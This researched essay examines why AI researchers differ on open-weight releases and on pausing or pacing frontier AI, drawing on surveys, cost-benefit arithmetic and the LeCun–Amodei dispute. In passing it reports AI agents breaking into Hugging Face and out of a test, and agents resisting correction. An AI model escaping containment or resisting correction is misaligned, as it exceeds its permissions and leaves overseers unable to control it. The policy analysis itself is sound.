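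The marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. On this test, K3.1 Pro adds no risk compared with DeepSeek's model but a very large amount compared with Kimi K3. This is an example of the problem of successive releases, and a developer could have used the same table to justify a less careful release. The figures also describe only the model as Moonshot published it. Others can train it further, and the test doesn't measure how much of the lost ability they could restore. Still, Maier considers Moonshot's account of deliberately weakening its model unusually frank for a product launch, and it shows that open release can come with precautions.

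Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from automated flaw-finding to be low because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The first assumption depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's overall score to the day the open model's weights became public.

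| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

No better open model had appeared by 3 December 2026, and Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days. The true lag is probably longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The score measures general ability, but Moonshot had deliberately limited its model's hacking ability.

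A lag of two to six months acts as an unplanned staged release. Defenders can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before criminals get an equally good open one. A large technology company may be able to do a lot in 64 days, but a small hospital that updates its software once a year can't. If institutions adapt slowly, as Narayanan himself argues, many are probably in the hospital's position. But the short lag also limits what any one country could gain by restricting open models. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was about three months behind Kimi, so an American ban on publishing weights would have left a better Chinese model on the internet.

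### LeCun against Amodei

The argument over openness became personal in November 2026, when LeCun responded to a video of Dario Amodei speaking to the US Senate in July 2023. Amodei had said that once a company releases a model's weights, controlling its use is "entirely out of your hands". Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers ever since GPT-2 in order to get open models "made illegal" and keep control himself. LeCun called this a new form of medieval obscurantism, and the circle around Amodei a messianic cult.

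The history of GPT-2 partly supports LeCun. Amodei was OpenAI's research director when the company withheld the full model in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. According to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese press report, Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of the model's output out of ten. The full version got 6.91, and a version half its size, which OpenAI had released that August, got 6.72, so publishing the full model by then added almost nothing. The test is weaker evidence that the original caution was foolish, because both versions were fairly credible and the test didn't compare them with a world in which neither was public. And even if the alarm about GPT-2 was false, that doesn't show that people are wrong to be alarmed about a model that exploits four fifths of the software flaws in a test.

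Amodei had not publicly answered LeCun's post by 25 November, but he had addressed the same accusation in July. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, and he argued that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. He asked for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, both open and closed, tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and action against distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s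 Karp*, reports that Amodei also disputes the claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

LeCun's claim that Amodei wants to make open models illegal therefore contradicts what Amodei has written. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Masnick argues that Anthropic opposes a ban while seeking to prohibit everything that makes open models good, and chip controls and limits on distillation would make it harder for Chinese companies to produce good open models. The same safety test would also be harder for open models to pass than for closed ones if testers had to assume that users would remove the safeguards. Whether the test would then be unfair or accurate depends on what the model can do without those safeguards.

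Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open competitors were weaker. LeCun runs his own company and spent years defending Meta's open releases while he worked there. These interests are a reason to check what Anthropic and LeCun say about the evidence, but they don't show how much harm a given model would do. Moonshot competes with Anthropic and has strong commercial reasons to favour open weights, yet it too decided to reduce its model's hacking ability before release.

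## Why do many of them oppose a pause?

Any company can restrain its own models, as Moonshot did with one, but a pause would have to restrain every leading developer at once. Researchers oppose a pause for different reasons. Some think the danger is too small or too distant. Others accept the danger but think that nobody could define or verify a halt, that rivals would carry on, or that leading companies would gain from rules that others can't afford to follow. Opponents also argue that a pause would delay AI's benefits, that progress might jump when it ended, and that engineers learn to make a technology safe by building it.

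### When a pause is worth its cost

All these objections fit into one inequality. A pause is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody pauses, *r* is the share of that risk the pause removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the pause. People who think the danger is small or distant have a low *p*. Delayed benefits and extra power for the leading companies add to *C*. The remaining objections are reasons to think *r* is low.

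Suppose *L* is 1,000 times *C*. The table gives the expected benefit of a pause as a multiple of its cost.

| *p* | *r* | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 20 |

The first row could describe a researcher in 2023 who gave AI a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. She vaguely assumed that a pause would remove a fifth of the risk, but thought the risk was too small to justify one. The second row gives her position in late 2026. She now puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, but she has looked into how a pause would work and thinks it would remove only one two-hundredth of the risk. The benefit is half the cost, so she still opposes a pause.

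If she had kept her original *r*, as in the third row, a pause would be worth twenty times its cost. Her opposition now depends entirely on the lower *r*, and a critic could fairly ask whether she would have looked for reasons to lower it if *p* had stayed small.

A pause could make *r* negative, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. In that case a higher *p* makes the pause look worse, so two people can become equally alarmed about AI and disagree more about what to do.

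Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks opponents often avoid the hardest case, in which humanity might survive only by restraining AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that anyone who admits this possibility and still rejects restraint is in effect saying "then our plan is to die". This is a good reply to people who treat a low *r* as something no one can change, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a particular pause wouldn't work and would support a better one.

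### How large and how near is the danger?

LeCun rejected an AI slowdown on 12 October 2026 while visiting Seoul. He said that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and argued that progress is too gradual for a superhuman system to appear suddenly. He also used the visit to promote his own line of research. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that he thought Korea could contribute its manufacturing strengths and AI talent to world models.

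He thinks that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. 박 also quotes him as saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. According to Forlini, he had already called Amodei "deluded".

The comparison with jets partly weakens his argument. Aviation authorities don't let an airliner carry passengers until it has passed their tests, and American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. If AI needs comparable standards, somebody must be able to stop a model that fails them.

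LeCun was also talking mainly about today's systems, while a pause would apply to the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could hijack computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

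Amodei wrote this in September 2026, so we can check his forecast by September 2027. But the disaster he describes is far smaller than extinction, so *L* is much lower. If the damage came to $500 billion, a pause that halved a 20 per cent chance of it would be worth at most $50 billion. A benefit of that size might more easily justify strict limits on agents, or a short delay, than a long halt to all frontier training.

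Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also think the danger is limited, because they expect people to keep control of AI systems even when those systems are capable. So they could still think *p* is low if AI passed every test LeCun has set for it.

A small *p* probably isn't the deciding factor for most researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey. Half of them gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, a 5 per cent risk justifies any pause that removes more than a fiftieth of that risk. A researcher with that estimate who still opposes a pause must think it would barely reduce the risk, or that *C* is far higher than the table assumes.

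### Could anyone define or verify it?

The March 2023 letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and critics asked how anyone would measure that power. Ng wrote at the time that only government intervention could realistically stop every team from enlarging its models, and he also opposed such intervention.

Large training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips from a specific supply chain. Carlsmith thinks this gives governments leverage, because data centres are much easier to detect than new research ideas. He is more worried about algorithms. Researchers can improve training methods with little equipment, so any computing power that inspectors miss becomes more useful every year.

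If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a hidden data centre with 1 per cent of the power used for a frontier model could train an equally capable one after a little over four years, provided its staff knew the latest methods. If methods improved tenfold a year, it could do so after two years. Counting chips might therefore make a short pause effective, but a decade-long pause would also require some control over research.

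In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a check that doesn't require a complete halt. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable. It then cuts that share to 19 per cent and moves most of the difference to serving customers and some to safety research.

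An auditor could measure the total fairly well, but would have trouble deciding what each experiment was for. For example, training an agent to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A company under pressure would have a strong incentive to label such work as safety research.

Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access an employee has. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station in banks, and calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has committed to it and begun working with such evaluators.

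Ending a pause creates a further problem. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which means deciding that a developer has made its next model safe enough to continue. An international body might need to see secret algorithms to make that decision, and rival countries would be reluctant to share them. If governments agreed only to halt, they could end up arguing about when to let developers continue just as the halt began to fail.

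### Would rivals carry on?

Opponents of a pause often point to China. In December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi trailed the best public closed models by roughly three months, so a six-month pause by American companies alone would last longer than that gap. American companies probably have better unreleased models, so their real lead is longer, but nobody in this debate puts it at many years.

Companies face the same difficulty with one another. Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company could trust the others to stop. *Pacing the Frontier* says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said going slower would give people much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

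This is a good argument against stopping alone, and therefore a reason to seek an agreement, though one may be very hard to get. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China had already dismissed the American companies' talk of pacing as a "Cold War tactic".

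The most direct disagreement is about what to do before there is an international deal. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If China then refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows.

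Amodei, by contrast, would keep America's lead over China but give up some of it to allow for caution. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, chiefly tighter chip controls. But those controls may also make China less willing to believe that an offer to slow down together is sincere.

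In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, most respondents did not want slower progress even if every project slowed down equally, so fear of rivals can't be the whole explanation for academics' views.

### Who would gain?

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs while companies with many small, specialised models could not, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. A $5 million annual audit would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $5 billion, but half if it earned $10 million.

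Legislators can deal with much of this by exempting small developers, as California's SB 1047 would have done. But small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

Sacks's objection also applies better to audits than to a pause. A halt at the frontier hurts the leading company most, because its competitors can keep improving until they reach the same level. Spinellis objected to the 2023 proposal for this reason. A short pause would mainly help those competitors, but one long enough for them to catch up might protect every established company from a newcomer with something better.

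Several people suspect the companies' motives without thinking the companies insincere. The technology industry analyst Ben Thompson argued in September that the leading laboratories would benefit from time to deal with what their own rapid progress had left unfinished. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that they may still sincerely want to slow down.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, and calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. His objection is a reason to give the decision to a public authority rather than to let development continue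 at full speed.

### What would the delay cost?

The harm of delay is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, faster progress would save people who would otherwise die during any pause.

For a rough estimate of the trade-off, suppose AI would eventually prevent a third of the 60 million or so deaths each year, and a six-month pause would delay this by six months. About 10 million more people would then die because of the pause. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, or 800 times as many, so the pause saves lives on average if *p* × *r* is more than 1 in 800. If *p* is 5 per cent, *r* has to exceed 2.5 per cent.

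If we also count the generations who would never be born, *L* becomes much larger. Even a tiny reduction in risk then justifies a pause, so opponents have to argue that *r* is zero or negative.

People who expect AI to change society slowly should probably use a smaller *C*. The 2023 letter would have left existing models on the market, so if hospitals and regulators are holding back medical progress, they could keep learning to use those models during a pause, and the benefits would arrive less than six months late. Slow diffusion therefore makes a pause seem less urgent but also less harmful, and it doesn't settle the question by itself.

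In an online discussion in April 2023, LeCun and Ng argued that governments should regulate products instead of research. This would avoid delaying discoveries. It works well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but less well when the harm happens during research, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

### What happens when it ends?

Some opponents fear that a pause would produce an "overhang", a stock of unused capacity that developers could exploit all at once. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year, and a company normally trains a new model every six months, each using twice as much computing power as the one before. After a two-year pause, the next model could use sixteen times as much as its predecessor, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from the failures of the three models in between.

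The pause wouldn't make that model more powerful than it would otherwise have been on the same date. Companies might even buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. The danger comes from the larger step, and governments could reduce it by raising the permitted limit gradually. Still, Carlsmith lists harm from overhangs among the ways restraint could backfire. This should also worry anyone who shares LeCun's confidence that AI advances gradually, because a pause would make progress less gradual.

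Whether engineers learn safety by building depends on timing. Amodei accepted that they did in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI was, in his view, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This made it hard for supporters of the March letter to say what they would do with the extra time.

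Amodei thinks current models have reversed the argument, because researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Researchers now have plenty to study, but not enough time to study each model before the next one replaces it. He believes that spending an extra year or two on making AI follow its developers' intentions could greatly reduce the risk.

This seems right about the present, but it shows why the advice to wait for better models can be a problem. People who follow it will always have a reason to build one more model, because they will learn more from the next one. They need to say in advance what they would have to learn, or what would have to go wrong, for them to stop.

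### The academics who signed

Many of the academics who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause had a looser aim, so they may disagree with all of this less than it first seems. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories. These were the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. Thirty-seven contributed, and 21 of them gave interviews.

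Almost none had signed the letter with much hope of a six-month pause, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and machine learning in Johannesburg, said that people sign such a document if they agree with it on balance.

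They had signed the letter mainly to get attention. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, and others hoped to hurry regulators or warn the public. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Their worries included misinformation, people's unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power, much the same harms that the letter's critics wanted to put first.

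But every one of them thought AI was developing too fast or with too little restraint. Phillip Isola of MIT blamed competition, and said many people think "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". Rosman thought waiting for a failure suited ordinary software, which developers can fix afterwards, but not a technology where people might have only one chance.

The sample is small and includes only people who signed, so it cannot show how academics in general saw the letter. It does show that counting signatures overstates support for a literal pause. The count may also mislead people about what signatories believe. Gary Marcus, for example, also signed, although he doubts that language models will lead to AGI.

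A later statement was harder to sign for such loose reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, another Turing Award winner.

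The ban has no fixed end, so it is stricter than the six-month pause. It is also narrower, because companies could keep improving models that fall short of superintelligence. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could support the ban and give up almost nothing. But nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce superintelligence, so enforcing the ban would probably require limits on less capable systems. The signatories did not specify those limits, which made agreement easier but left the hardest questions unresolved.

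### From pausing to pacing

In 2026 the most prominent calls for restraint came from inside the AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July and 1,171 later, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

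Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and it can make sense even for someone who opposes a pause today. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that later evidence will put us in the third row of the table, where a pause is worth twenty times its cost, *C*. Working brakes would then bring a net gain of 19 times *C*, so their expected value now is 1.9 times *C*. They are worth building unless they cost more than that or someone is likely to misuse them. On misuse, Carlsmith mainly fears that international controls would concentrate power and centralise AI development, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments.

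Amodei went further in his two essays. In September he proposed embedded evaluators, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model and submit to outside testing. He also proposed a legal waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

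He still rejected a pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try a 14-day version of the waiting period. It had also delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures would gain. The last estimate in the table is Larsen and Dean's, and the rest come from Lifland's post.

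| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
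| 15 per cent cap on computing power for improving capabilities | Runaway self-improvement | about a year |

Repeated waits presumably add so little because a company can go on using its previous model during each one. All these figures are very uncertain, and they come from people who favour a pause and have a reason to find milder measures inadequate. But if the figures are roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would gain at most five months, and he thinks it would take an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. The rest would have to come from his other proposals, such as limits on the overall pace.

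Voluntary promises had not visibly slowed AI development by early November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that estimate with Amodei's appeals. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws.

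The line between pacing and a pause is also less clear than Amodei suggests. He wants the government to be able to block the training of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's leaders proposed in late November that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. Either rule would halt development above some level until a developer met a condition, which would amount to a pause for any company that failed to meet it. Unlike a general pause, though, either rule would let development continue by default.

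### Does the opposition extend to pacing?

None of the main surveys asked researchers about pausing AI. In AI Impacts' survey, a minority preferred a moderate slowdown, and far fewer preferred a drastic one.

The academics who have spoken publicly hold a range of positions. LeCun rejects pacing for much the same reasons he rejects a pause, and Jordan doesn't take the companies' talk of slowing down seriously. Karpf wants restraint, but not under Amodei's direction. Bengio wants controls like those on nuclear arms, backed by treaties and democratic safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). On the day that interview appeared, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent its president an open letter, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026).

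Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, criticises pacing as too weak and wants AI development to stop. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After reading Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

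Whether an opponent of a pause should also oppose pacing depends on their objection. Someone who mainly fears lost benefits or a sudden jump afterwards can readily accept a waiting period, because it sacrifices few benefits and development continues in smaller steps. Someone who thinks *p* is tiny has no reason to accept even that. Fear of regulatory capture may be a stronger objection to pacing than to a pause, since pacing requires permanent audits and regular dealings between regulators and the largest companies. A researcher who opposes a pause only because nobody could verify it has good reason to support the July signatories' request to work out how to verify one.

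## How far do careers, funding and access explain the position?

Academic researchers have arguments for open release and against a pause, but their jobs may also have made those arguments attractive. Universities reward publication, can't afford to train frontier models and rarely have access to unreleased ones. Some researchers receive funding from technology companies, and many who expect rapid progress may have left academia to work for one. These factors would explain some of the beliefs much better than others.

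### The habit of publishing

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021 to describe how AI researchers share their work. In a typical project, researchers train a model that includes a new idea, compare it with similar models on standard tasks, write a paper of about eight pages for a conference such as NeurIPS, and put the code online. Anyone may then use the ideas. The researchers can insist on a citation but have no say in what others do with the work. They see the code as like a biologist's lab notebook, because other people need it to repeat the experiment.

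Careers in machine learning depend on publishing. Job advertisements often ask for first-author papers at the big conferences, and both universities and companies consider publications when deciding promotions. A researcher who keeps a model private makes her results harder to check and may get less credit for them. Researchers are therefore expected to justify withholding their work rather than sharing it. Shevlane writes that AI systems at first have a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific results and not as hazardous machines. Other researchers resisted attempts to change this.

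The norm probably explains why researchers favour openness by default, but they don't apply it rigidly. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, far fewer insisted on sharing trained models than on sharing methods, and academics answered much like people in industry. The norm is useful because it lets people catch one another's mistakes. But it developed for things like optical experiments and photographs of beetles, to use Shevlane's comparisons, and it gives little guidance on whether to release a program that can break into a hospital's computers.

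The conference system may also favour work on near-term harms. A team can measure an existing system's error rate in time for a deadline, but for years nobody could run an experiment on an AI agent that resisted correction. Such agents now exist, so if this was part of the reason academics put present harms first, its effect should be fading.

### Computing power

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of those from universities. Industry still dominated in 2024, when it produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models, according to Stanford's AI Index. In a 2024 survey of 50 academics by Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University, only about a tenth could use the H100, then Nvidia's standard processor for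 training large models.

Academics have a direct stake in open weights, because a researcher who can't train a large model can only look inside one that somebody else has released. The Californian academics who opposed SB 1047 made this point. But access can't be the whole explanation, since LeCun defended open release just as firmly while he worked at Meta, which had plenty of processors.

The shortage is a poor explanation for opposing a pause. The March 2023 letter exempted most research, and freezing the largest models would have given universities a chance to catch up. A professor who cared only about her own standing might have welcomed a pause, unless she relied on companies to keep releasing better open models. Resentment of the companies could also have pushed academics towards supporting one. In the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.9 per cent of answers named the concentration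 of power as the greatest worry. One respondent complained that a few corporations control AI through "compute, data, labor, software frameworks".

### Unreleased models

Staff at AI companies can use a model months before outsiders and see how it changes their own work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that staff used interactively. Employees wrote more code each and closed more sales. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A professor who mostly uses a chatbot to edit grant proposals has not seen AI change work this much.

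Early access by itself can't explain forecasts that differ by decades. A professor can try an AI company's new model a few months after its staff do, so if delay were the only problem, she should come to share their view a few months later. But she may never work in an organisation that has rebuilt itself around AI. That experience is useful evidence of how much AI can speed up a software company with few outside constraints, but much weaker evidence about hospitals or courts.

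### Money from industry

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that large technology companies had funded more than half of the computer science faculty with traceable funding at four leading universities. Such money might make academics reluctant to support rules that would hurt their sponsors.

UCL's respondents showed little sign of this. They tended to object to the industry's influence over research and to want AI's creators held responsible for its effects. According to Tech Brew, academics were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need a creator's explicit permission before training on their work. Companies also have different interests, with Nvidia gaining from open models and Anthropic from closed ones, so knowing that a researcher has industry funding isn't enough to tell which policy that funding would favour. Funding may influence which questions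 academics study more than how they answer a survey.

### Who leaves

Universities could also become more sceptical of rapid AI progress without anyone changing their mind, if the people who expect it are more likely to leave for industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Suppose 100 people finish their doctorates and half of them expect rapid progress. If 80 per cent of that half and 60 per cent of the others go into industry, 70 people leave, as in 2020. Those who expect rapid progress then make up a third of the people who stay at universities (10 of 30) and 57 per cent of those who go into industry (40 of 70).

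The surveys don't show this pattern for industry as a whole. UCL and AI Impacts both found that academics and industry researchers held similar views on extinction, and in UCL's data industry researchers complained more about hype. But "industry" includes banks and car makers, and selection is much more plausible at frontier companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Many of them presumably expected powerful AI before Anthropic had built anything, so what they later saw inside the company can't fully explain why they disagree with professors.

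### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Another possible explanation is that sceptics haven't read the arguments they reject. Field tested this in his survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers. About 100 were PhD students in machine learning and about 20 were his LinkedIn contacts. He also wrote to safety researchers from the ERA fellowship, a Cambridge programme that funded the study. Two thirds of his respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

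The table gives each group's average agreement with four of his statements, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
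| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics' views here are much closer to those of people in industry than to those of safety researchers. On average, academics are only slightly sceptical about AI catastrophe, and most agree that researchers should be concerned about it.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Seventy per cent of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 63 per cent said the same of scalable oversight.

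People who knew AI safety terms were more worried about AI. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises".

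The correlation is weak. When squared, it implies that familiarity statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. It is also unclear which came first. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Both may also come from a third source, such as friends in the field who pass on the vocabulary along with the concern.

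The safety researchers alone may have produced most of the correlation. Every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. They were much less sceptical than everyone else, and knowing these terms is part of their job. If they averaged 3.5 on his 0-to-4 familiarity scale, the correlation would be roughly −0.15 to −0.2 even if familiarity had no connection with worry among the other respondents.

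One part of the survey could have separated cause from effect. Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Worry rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. It also tested only five minutes' reading of an extract, which is a poor guide to the effect of knowing the literature.

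Someone can also have thought of an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. That is much of what "instrumental convergence" means, though 63 per cent of respondents barely knew the phrase. Some 44 per cent of academics barely knew Markov random fields, a standard topic in their subject. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did, and sceptics are likely to cite this if their unfamiliarity with safety terms is used to dismiss them.

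### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues reverse the argument from unfamiliarity, writing that people closest to a technology are likely to be less certain about it than those "at one stage removed". The idea goes back to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who described a "certainty trough" in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance.

MacKenzie drew a curve of people's uncertainty against their distance from where knowledge is made. The trough is the dip in the middle. Engineers who tested missile guidance systems were quite uncertain, because they knew how many assumptions lay behind each result. Managers and officers who were committed to the missiles but did none of the testing heard the results without most of the doubts, and were the most confident. People further away, who distrusted the whole enterprise or preferred bombers, were very uncertain.

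In a passage quoted by Tech Brew, the UCL team wrote that its results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment". The phrase comes from a poem by Thomas Campbell, and the sociologist Harry Collins used it to describe how a scientific finding looks more certain to people who weren't in the laboratory.

The survey supports this only loosely, because it measured disagreement, not uncertainty. Researchers are divided over whether AGI is inevitable, but each may be completely sure. The phrase is also misleading if "enchantment" means enthusiasm. In a British government survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 36 per cent of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers said the same. MacKenzie's curve fits these figures better than the phrase does, since many members of the public may belong at its far end.

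Some evidence suggests that using AI lowers people's expectations of it. Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) describes a survey of more than 2,400 researchers by the publisher Wiley. The share who used AI rose from 57 to 84 per cent in a year, while researchers' expectations of what it could already do fell. At Anthropic, however, people use AI very heavily and still have very high expectations of it.

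### Professors and company staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and the table shows some of them.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
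| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% | over 50% |
| AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

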